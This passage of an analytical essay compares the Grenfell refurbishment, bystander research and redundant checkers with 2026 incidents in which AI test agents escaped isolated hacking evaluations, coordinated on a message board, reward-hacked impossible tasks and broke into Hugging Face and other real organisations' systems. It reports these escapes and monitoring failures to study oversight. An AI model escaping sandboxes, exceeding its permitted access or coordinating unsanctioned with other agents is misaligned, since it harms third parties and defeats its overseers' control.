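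The TMO had also hired fire engineers, Exova, to write a fire safety strategy for the refurbished tower. Exova wrote in its drafts that the changes would not make fire spread worse on the outside, and that a later version would confirm this. Anyone who read only the first claim would have thought that an expert had settled the question. Nobody made sure that Exova produced the later version. As with the CIA report that an officer put on hold "for now" in January 2000, nobody had the job of noticing that the strategy was unfinished.

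Building control was the last check. The council had five weeks to pass or reject the plans, and it had to consult the fire authority before passing them. This process should have exposed design mistakes before work began, but it did not. In 2016 the council issued a completion certificate. Legally, such a certificate is evidence that a building complies, but not conclusive evidence, so a firm that treated the council's approval as a guarantee was relying on an assurance the council had not given.

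The inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing the materials "thought that responsibility for their suitability and safety lay with someone else". This is the fourth of the six mechanisms, an untested assumption about another group, and it recurred at almost every link in the chain. It also created a problem of many hands, and the inquiry divided blame among more than half a dozen organizations.

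The firms testified after the fire, when each had legal and financial reasons to say that a duty belonged to someone else, so their testimony is imperfect evidence of what they believed in 2014. Grenfell was also only partly a boundary failure, since a competent architect or cladding specialist would have rejected the panels. The firms' misplaced reliance on one another explains why nobody else caught the architect's and specialist's mistakes.

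### The manufacturers

The inquiry found that the manufacturers, unlike the other firms, had been dishonest. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed from the market test results from the mid-2000s in which the cassette form burned much more dangerously than flat panels riveted in place. Arconic has rejected any claim that it sold an unsafe product. Celotex passed a fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it did not mention in its marketing. Kingspan used a 2005 test of a single wall to promote its insulation for tall buildings, and continued to do so after changing the product.

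A mistaken assumption between honest firms is easy to correct. If Rydon had asked Exova whether it had approved the panels, Exova would have said no. A manufacturer that is hiding its test results may just answer with another false assurance, so the buyer needs evidence that the manufacturer does not control, and the manufacturer needs a reason to fear being caught. The mistaken assumptions and the concealment also made each other worse, since each buyer could suppose that another firm had checked the claims in the sales literature.

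The dishonesty does not excuse the designers, because the inquiry judged that a reasonably competent architect would have recognised that the insulation and panels were combustible and unsuitable.

### The student at the intercom

In diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less obliged to act because others could. The classic experiment on it followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. *The New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched the attack and none had called the police, but later researchers have questioned that account.

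In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student heard one or more recorded voices. One voice mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out whether anyone else was responding. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave her room and report the emergency.

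Of the students who thought they were alone with the victim, 85 per cent reported the seizure before his microphone cut out, about two minutes after he began to speak. The figure fell to 62 per cent among students who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. All the students who thought they were alone eventually acted, compared with 62 per cent of those in the largest group.

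Darley and Latané suggested that the listeners shared both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and that each could imagine somebody else had already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Those who knew about other listeners said that this had not affected them, although the results showed a large effect. People may therefore be bad at recognizing how much they rely on others.

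Extra listeners give a victim more people who might help, but make each one less likely to act. The paper gives the chance that at least one of *n* people helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is the chance that any one of them does. With the percentages above, that chance is 85 per cent for one bystander, 86 per cent for two and 84 per cent for five. The larger number of listeners almost exactly offset each one's lower chance of helping by the end of the seizure, but not in its early stages. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had acted about half the time, and nobody in the largest groups had.

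Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, later combined the results of many studies and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present. They found a weaker effect when the emergency was dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when the bystanders were not strangers to one another. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) goes further, interpreting the same results to mean that the effect disappears in violent emergencies and can even reverse.

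Real emergencies also look less bleak than the Genovese story. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and the odds of some intervention rose by a factor of about 1.1 with each additional bystander. Even a calming touch counted as an intervention, and the cameras mostly covered nightlife and business districts. The researchers also cautioned against inferring cause from a correlation, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*.

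The footage does not overturn the experiment, because they measure different things. In the average conflict, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so most still did nothing. But a crowd usually includes at least one person who helps, which may be enough.

### From strangers to firms under contract

Like the student at the intercom, staff at a firm on a large building project know that others are involved, see little of what those others are doing, and can expect to share any blame. They also know that a public official has to approve the plans. The experiment provides no good evidence on whether people relax further when someone with more expertise is involved. In one version the other listener claimed to be a medical student with emergency experience, and all the subjects still went for help, but there were only five of them.

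The differences matter more. The student had minutes to act and no way to speak to the others, whereas the firms had years and could talk by phone and at regular meetings. Each firm also had particular duties under its contract and was paid to perform them. The student knew that something was wrong, but nothing in the inquiry's findings about Studio E, Rydon or Harley suggests that their staff knew the wall was deadly and waited for someone else to object. They never established that it was deadly, because each firm thought another was responsible for checking.

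The limits that Fischer and colleagues found offer little reassurance here. Visible danger gets people to act, as in a street fight, but a combustible panel looks much like a safe one. Knowing each other might have helped the firms, as it helped bystanders. However, a firm has a motive to avoid responsibility that a bystander mostly lacks, since accepting responsibility for a design means accepting legal liability for it. The experiment makes it easier to believe that decent people can leave a task to others without noticing, but it cannot show that this happened at Grenfell.

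### When more checkers make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the risk of nuclear terrorism. Redundancy means having more than one person or part able to do the same job, so that if one fails, another can cover. Sagan described three ways it can backfire, and Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* later tested them in a simulation.

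An added part can bring a fault that disables all the others. A third engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all its power, but that engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an added guard may secretly work for the attackers. People may also shirk because they know that others are on duty, a point for which Sagan draws on the bystander research. People who feel protected may also take greater risks, as when NASA's reviewers accepted damage to one O-ring partly because the joint had another.

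How many faults go undetected depends heavily on how checkers behave, as an invented example shows. Suppose a design office makes 1,000 dangerous faults and a careful checker working alone misses 10 per cent of them.

| Invented case | Faults each checker misses | Faults that get past everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 100 | 100 |
| Three careful checkers, errors independent | 100 | 1 |
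| Three relaxed checkers, errors independent | 500 | 125 |
| Three careful checkers, half their errors shared | 100 | about 50 |

If the three careful checkers make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all of them miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If each relaxes because of the other two and misses half the faults, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent for one careful checker working alone. The three do worse than the lone checker only if each misses more than about 46 per cent of faults, over four times the lone checker's rate.

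In the last row, all three checkers stay careful, but none of them can see 50 of the 1,000 faults, perhaps because they all rely on the same misleading certificate. Each checker also misses 50 of the other 950 faults at random, so each still misses 100 in total and looks as good as before. Together they catch nearly all of the 950, but the 50 hidden faults get through. A fourth checker who relied on the same certificate would make almost no difference. AI safety researchers also worry that their techniques might fail together.

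Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's warning but showed how heavily the results depend on the assumptions. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The best force then has two guards, who are 84 per cent effective together, and a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by a twentieth of its current level, the combined figure rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there as many more guards are added. More guards could also make each one braver, because some at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack they could not win. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged.

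Yellman (2006) argued in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. George Apostolakis, a specialist in risk analysis, doubted that guards count as redundant, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, insider threats made security worse, while shirking wasted effort and increased the harm insiders did. Overconfidence alone did not backfire. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not how real guards behave.

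Experiments on paired checkers provide more direct evidence, and they mostly favour adding a second checker. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search images for rare targets, a task similar to reading breast X-rays. The second inspector spent significantly less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but neither inspector reduced their effort when the second could not see the marks. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

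Cymek's review of earlier work is less reassuring about people who monitor a machine at the same time. In one study, pairs checked no more of an automated system's decisions than one person did alone, and in two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Sagan's most striking examples do. Relaxed checking often cancels some or all of the benefit of an extra checker, but the evidence seldom shows extra checkers doing worse than one.

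Having several firms at Grenfell gave even less protection than duplicate inspection, because the firms were not duplicate inspectors. Two radiologists who read the same X-ray both know that reading it is their job, whereas Studio E, Rydon and Harley each thought the check was someone else's, and a firm that does not check catches no errors. Even if all three had checked, their errors would have been partly shared, because they would have relied on the same manufacturers' claims and the same guidance, which did not mention panel cores.

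Engineers usually deal with shared failures by making the backup different from the original and keeping the two apart. Jones (2025), a NASA engineer, recommends this but warns that the two can still share weaknesses. For a wall, at least one checker would burn a sample instead of reading the certificate. Celotex's 2014 test shows that someone independent of the manufacturer also has to see what goes into the test rig.

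## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had between six and seven weeks from the first recorded sighting of trouble to the harm. That was less time than the firms at Grenfell, which had years to ask one another about the wall, but OpenAI's staff all worked for the same company. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, described the immediate consequences as limited, but noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

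Almost everything known about who saw what comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Both describe the agents in far more detail than the staff. Many of the times are precise to the minute and probably reliable. But OpenAI gives few reasons for its employees' decisions, and it has an interest in how readers judge those decisions.

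### What staff saw before the intrusion

The agents that broke out were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and what safeguards its products will need. It switches off some safeguards during the test to measure the model's full ability, so most of the protection comes from the isolated environment.

The first signs appeared in May, while OpenAI was still training some of the models. Agents began to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the messages and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said what the team did next. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* described the episode as a failure to raise the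 alarm.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI has not explained this advice or said who received it.

Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and programs on it, which meant the intruder had administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route that had given them control and started using a rebuilt server. OpenAI told the maker of the server's software about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

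The leaders of that response did not know that the agents had a message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The responders of 27 June had found the board eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server happened to clear the messages, but OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so somebody who knew about the board could probably still have read them.

Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. Nobody at OpenAI noticed this second escape (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and from 10 to 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson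 and Ford, 2026).

### Two companies investigating the same intrusion

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The programmer Simon Willison found this notable in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Any large customer might have asked the same question, and Hugging Face could not identify the attacker. But less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found an intruder on its agents' test server. The people who contacted Hugging Face either did not know this or did not think it relevant.

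A third security alert led OpenAI's staff back to the agents on 19 July. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected, and asked the company to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

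Once the two companies compared evidence, they made the link within a day. It is unclear from the accounts when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name. If it had the name by 17 July, a fuller conversation then could have revealed the link three days sooner, although a company under attack has good reason not to show its evidence to every customer who asks. The delay mattered mostly to OpenAI, because the agents were still breaking into its research systems on 19 July.

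### Which mechanisms were at work

The six mechanisms fit different steps, and OpenAI's silence about its employees' reasons leaves most of the matches uncertain.

| Step | Mechanism that fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the messages and the internet access | Information not passed on | OpenAI has not said whom the team told |
| 27 June: responders trace the activity to the test, and the run continues | Nobody with a clear decision right to stop | Someone may have had the right and chosen not to use it |
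| 5 July: leaders of the response do not know about the message board | Information not passed on | The finding may have been in a record that nobody had the job of following up |
| 5 to 6 July: staff fix the server but not the agents' behaviour | A warning put in the wrong category | Leaders lacked some of the facts they needed to categorise it |
| 7 July: tests resume | An untested assumption about another group | OpenAI has not said what the testers understood about the repair |
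| 8 to 13 July: no software monitors the agents' reasoning | Checking relaxed because others check | OpenAI has not said that it relied on the isolation instead |
| 17 July: OpenAI asks about its own data | An untested assumption about another group | The question was a normal one for a customer |

The evidence about who had the authority to decide on 27 June is indirect. On-call staff "advised", which suggests that the decision was someone else's to make, or that nobody was sure whose it was. OpenAI later promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which it would have had little reason to do if its staff already knew.

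Monitoring is the weakest match in the table. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble. The software covered many training runs and most of the agents that wrote code for the company, but not these tests. Staff may have thought a sealed environment needed less monitoring. But OpenAI says its monitoring had historically concentrated on coding, so the tests may have been left out simply because monitoring began there.

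The second mechanism, in which people share information but no one is responsible for acting on it, may explain what happened between 27 June and 5 July better than the table suggests. Several responders had worked out the main facts, but the run continued with the agents still in control of the server. OpenAI's account does not indicate that anyone was assigned to return to the question after the on-call staff gave their advice.

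### Was a sign of misalignment handled as a security fault?

A security fault is a weakness that lets something in or out. Misalignment, in this case, meant that the agents were willing to use forbidden methods to get a good result. The disagreement over whether a model's escape is an alignment problem or a security problem mattered in practice because each answer implied a different fix.

The response of 5 to 7 July is the best evidence that OpenAI chose the wrong category. Staff quickly closed the hole, replaced the credentials and told the manufacturer, as a good security team would with a faulty server. These steps did not address why the agents were looking for holes, and the agents then found another route out. The tests included tasks that may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks,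 and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An alignment specialist who had seen the messages on 5 July might well have wanted to know this before letting the same models try again.

OpenAI's often-quoted statement that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" is about the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI connected to its own agents only on 20 July, so it is not evidence of what anyone thought on 27 June or 5 July. The statement comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that it updated through the summer. If the leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed, they could not have put it in the wrong category. The failure in that case was that the information was not passed on to them.

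The responders of 27 June did know, and they still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI has not published their reasoning, but the responders may have thought that agents in a hacking test were bound to do some hacking. If so, they mistook misalignment for normal test behaviour rather than for a security fault, much as NASA's reviewers came to treat damaged O-rings as a normal result of flying.

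Labelling the incident a security matter should also have been enough to keep the tests closed for longer. The agents first gained administrator access to the server on 26 June, nine days before responders found the compromise, and few security teams would treat that as minor. The wrong label can therefore explain why OpenAI repaired the server and left the agents alone, but it explains much less well why the tests resumed after two days.

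Schedule pressure may explain the quick restart better. Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported the exchange in a story carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to paragraphs reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

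The warning was in the right category and reached people who could act on it, so this was not a boundary failure. It resembles the teleconference before Challenger's launch more than the cable about Hazmi's flight. But it does not settle what happened in July, because the e-mails predated the incident and were about monitoring in general, not the message board, and the published accounts do not connect the executives who answered them with the restart.

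The category reading therefore explains the early July repair well but only partly explains the rest of the sequence. The most damaging decision may have been the advice of 27 June, when staff had two weeks' notice and most of the facts. The reason for that advice is still unknown.

### Who heard about it outside the company

The choice of category also affected whom OpenAI told. Companies routinely report a software flaw to its maker, and OpenAI did so one day after it discovered the compromise. Its account of those days mentions no similar notice to anyone about the agents' behaviour.

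A second case showed the same difference. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki and used it to swap tips about cheating on tests. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this. It called the case misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Fortune also described an allegation that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

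OpenAI was right that a standard was missing, and SiliconANGLE noted that the company said security incidents and misalignment were becoming harder to tell apart. Laws may not fill the gap, since Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI never meant to release that model. Calling an event misalignment could therefore bring in the right specialists but remove the clearest reason to tell outsiders.

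OpenAI changed its practice later in September. It said it had notified dozens of third parties after a wider review of its models' behaviour online, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The review covered some behaviour that was not a security breach, such as agents posting unwanted material on other people's websites.

### Triggers, teams, decision rights and 30 minutes

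OpenAI conceded that agents can behave in ways that do not fit traditional safety or security categories, and that recognising such behaviour may take several kinds of specialist. It said it would add a protocol for misalignment to its existing plan for AI safety incidents.

The protocol's severity triggers will list the behaviours that staff must escalate and the response each severity level requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The triggers will apply whether software or an employee detects the behaviour. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety staff, and clarify who has the authority to pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

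The most concrete change is a 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts from the software that now monitors the models' reasoning and actions. These alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

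A rough check against OpenAI's own chronology suggests that the rule would probably have helped most on 19 July. The security tool raised its alert at 12.03 p.m. UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 5.37 p.m. In between, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A pause by about 12.35 p.m. would have come before they gained that access, provided that staff had rated the alert as severe and the pause had worked.

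On 27 June the result would have depended on what counts as a false alert. The activity was real, but a responder who expected hacking from a hacking test might still have dismissed it. The severity triggers could have prevented this, because the responders had found both a way into other parts of the network and agents coordinating without permission. The late May sighting did not come from a software alert, so the protocol would have worked only if the team had recognised a trigger and reported it.

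Named teams and a clear right to approve a restart would have mattered most between 5 and 7 July. An alignment specialist working on the response might have asked about the messages, and a named person would have had to decide whether to restart. That person could still have approved it, since a decision right establishes who decides but doesn't prevent poor judgement, especially when the same person has to meet a release date.

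OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, and the company ran its monitors on records of the incident afterwards. But its staff had already received much earlier warnings, from the alert of 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, and the sighting in May, more than six weeks before it. Earlier detection would have helped only if people had then acted differently.

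Thirty minutes is also a long time for agents. On 11 July they obtained confidential data from Hugging Face three minutes after setting up the attempt. OpenAI has partly acknowledged this problem. It is building tools that can end a test if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Such tools will sometimes stop harmless work. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how often this would happen, and frequent false alarms would tempt staff to dismiss alerts quickly.

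### Evidence since August

There is little public evidence yet that the new rules work. When OpenAI published the technical report, it was still "developing" the severity triggers and promised to specify the teams and decision rights later. The summary published the same day was worded more confidently and described steps the company had already taken, including the paging system.

OpenAI has since reported more incidents, but the details it gave in September do not show whether its new safeguards work. On 25 September it disclosed that agents had sent training and test data to outside services, and said this had happened before it introduced the safeguards. The disclosure is therefore evidence about the scale of the original problem. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to release, including incident response and disclosure.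 A published procedure is only weak evidence that staff follow it under pressure; NASA also had rules for reporting launch constraints, and staff did not always follow them.

Better evidence would be a record of the severe alerts since August, showing how long staff took to decide on each, how many runs they paused and how many of those pauses proved unnecessary. A few drills, in which responders received a real alert without knowing it was a drill, would provide evidence that ordinary records cannot.

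OpenAI's willingness to stop costly work is more encouraging. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold as of 26 August. But executives made these decisions after a public embarrassment, and the protocol has to work when an on-call employee faces an ambiguous alert that nobody outside the company has heard about.

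OpenAI employees said the company had not put security first, and independent researchers said it did not at first take their reports of security flaws seriously, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the New York Times story. Employees also said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the daily security decisions. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every report seriously, has channels for internal concerns and acts promptly on flaws that researchers report, but he accepted that it needed to improve faster.

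Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had already raised concerns about security practices before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If these accounts are right, part of OpenAI's problem was that nothing changed after people raised concerns, and clearer routes for escalation will not fix that.

### The critics and the argument from hindsight

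Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he also asked for "radical transparency", the release of details for others to study and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the technical report fell short of that. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he called it corporate and box-checking, and objected that it contained essentially none of the employees' reasoning. He accepted that the action plan had some good points, but thought OpenAI wrongly saw the problem as mostly ordinary. The missing reasoning matters because the right remedy depends on it. If the team that saw the messages in May did not understand them, it needs training. If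 it understood them but did not know whom to tell, it needs a named contact. If staff expected their managers to ignore a warning, they need different managers or some protection from them. OpenAI's remedies deal mainly with the second possibility, but the company has not shown that this was the cause.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to assess the models' behaviour, so the outside inquiry did not cover the decisions of OpenAI's staff. Jackson and Ford report that three researchers had six days to examine a period OpenAI chose, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives a narrower period, from 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the sighting in late May or the approach to Hugging Face on 17 July, and Fortune's also leaves out the alert of 27 June and the July outage. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers, but object that the company under investigation chose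 the investigators and what they could see.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism, of the word "misalignment" itself. It argues that talk of rogue agents hides the choices of the managers who designed the test environment, and could help the company defend itself. The paper has a point about blame, since OpenAI's managers chose to run the test with fewer safeguards and to resume it on 7 July, whatever the agents then did. But investigators who drop the idea of misalignment altogether may repeat the mistake of early July and look only for the hole in the server. An inquiry can examine both the managers' responsibility for the test and the agents' behaviour, which nobody had ordered.

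OpenAI's main reply appeals to hindsight, conceding in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In the summary, OpenAI instead uses "should have" and admits that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. In August it said it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and testing, so a fuller explanation may follow.

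The staff's early decisions are easier to excuse than their later ones. Models often find unintended shortcuts to a reward, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI says it deals with such cases constantly. In late May, one agent's odd messages may have looked like another routine case, and Wohlstetter's point about signals and noise applies. It applies less to 27 June, when responders had already connected the messages, the network activity and the test. By 7 July the company had dealt with two security alerts about the same server in ten days. That was enough for a reasonable manager to keep the tests closed until somebody could explain the agents' behaviour, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

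A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, including California and Florida, have opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Their investigators may be able to find out more than the company has chosen to publish. The most useful evidence would be any correspondence between the team that saw the messages in late May and its managers.

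## Warnings between companies, testers and police, 2025 to 2026

The staff who missed the signs before the Hugging Face break-in all worked for OpenAI, so one chief executive could have ordered them to talk to each other. Nobody has that power over both an AI laboratory and the outside firm that tests its models, or over both a chatbot company and the police. Separate organizations like these can pass on warnings reliably only if they have agreed beforehand who will tell whom.

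### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular, a three-year-old Tel Aviv company, builds simulated computer networks in which AI laboratories test how well their models can hack. In a typical exercise, the model must break into another machine and retrieve secret text. As in OpenAI's own hacking tests, the models run with some safeguards switched off, so safety depends heavily on isolation. During Irregular's tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organizations.

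The instructions for Anthropic's model, Claude, stated that its environment was a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic believed this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in some places and a "misconfiguration" in others. A misconfiguration would be an ordinary mistake, such as someone at Irregular forgetting to close the connection. But if Irregular thought the test was supposed to have internet access and Anthropic thought it wasn't, this would be a boundary failure, because each company could have done its part properly.

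Irregular's statements support both readings. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August 2026, the company wrote that it had provided internet access unintentionally, but also that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. It promised to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers to prevent further misunderstandings. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the tests had run without their isolation controls configured, and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. The most likely explanation is that Irregular made a simple mistake, which went uncaught because neither company had clearly taken on the job of checking the connection.

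A second mistake made the first more harmful. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for one scenario, and their background check missed a real website with a matching name. The instructions gave the location of the simulated target, and nearly all the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few runs models attacked the real website.

Either company could have found the open connection by trying to load an outside web page from a test machine. Anthropic later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which Irregular handled in these tests. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it later concluded that this effort had missed evaluations,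 "third-party evaluations above all".

Irregular's mistake also meant that Anthropic wrongly told Claude there was no internet access, which gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone has set up the environment wrongly.

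### Who found out first

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and two of the three organizations, but could not reach the third at first. Neither of the two organizations it reached had noticed anything.

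Irregular then passed the warning on within days. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July about a similar incident. Meta also said it had heard from Irregular, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. In August, however, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January, so some of the tests had been exposed to the internet about six months before anybody noticed.

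The incidents were hard to detect partly because they were rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. Irregular put the rate across its advanced simulations at fewer than 1 in 10,000, and said the trouble usually began after hundreds of steps. Its logs were also full of suspicious activity, since the models were supposed to be hacking. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test records. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of the six runs. Testing the connection would have been much more effective than reading records, because the fault was in the environment and could be found without catching a rare run.

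A test by the UK's AI Security Institute that July suggests that closer monitoring can help staff contain problems quickly. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and in 19 cases they took actions outside the test's limits. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. But the institute did not tell OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the cases, until 3 August.

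### One fault, four announcements

Anthropic published its account on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed in early August. Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's account. Irregular had known about the underlying fault throughout that time. When a reporter asked in August whether other clients were affected, the firm said it could not go into further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google had not yet commented.

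Irregular had reason to be discreet, because it tests unreleased models for rival companies and might lose clients if it publicised their failures. But its discretion left readers in August counting three affected laboratories instead of four. Google could have corrected the count, since Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Irregular also said it had made sure the affected parties were told, but not when or by whom. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular's post gave no dates and did not name anyone responsible for the corrections, so outsiders could not check its claims.

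The common supplier changes how alarming the four cases look. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four laboratories independently losing control of their models would be evidence of what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. A mistake by a common supplier also resembles the shared errors that weaken a set of checkers. Only a few firms have the skills for this work, so several laboratories are likely to depend on the same one, and a single mistake can affect all of them.

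Anthropic at first took a view close to Constantin's, describing its incidents as nearer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its view on 9 September, after its researchers had replayed parts of the records with altered evidence. They concluded that the models were biased towards believing they were in a simulation and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly worked out that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

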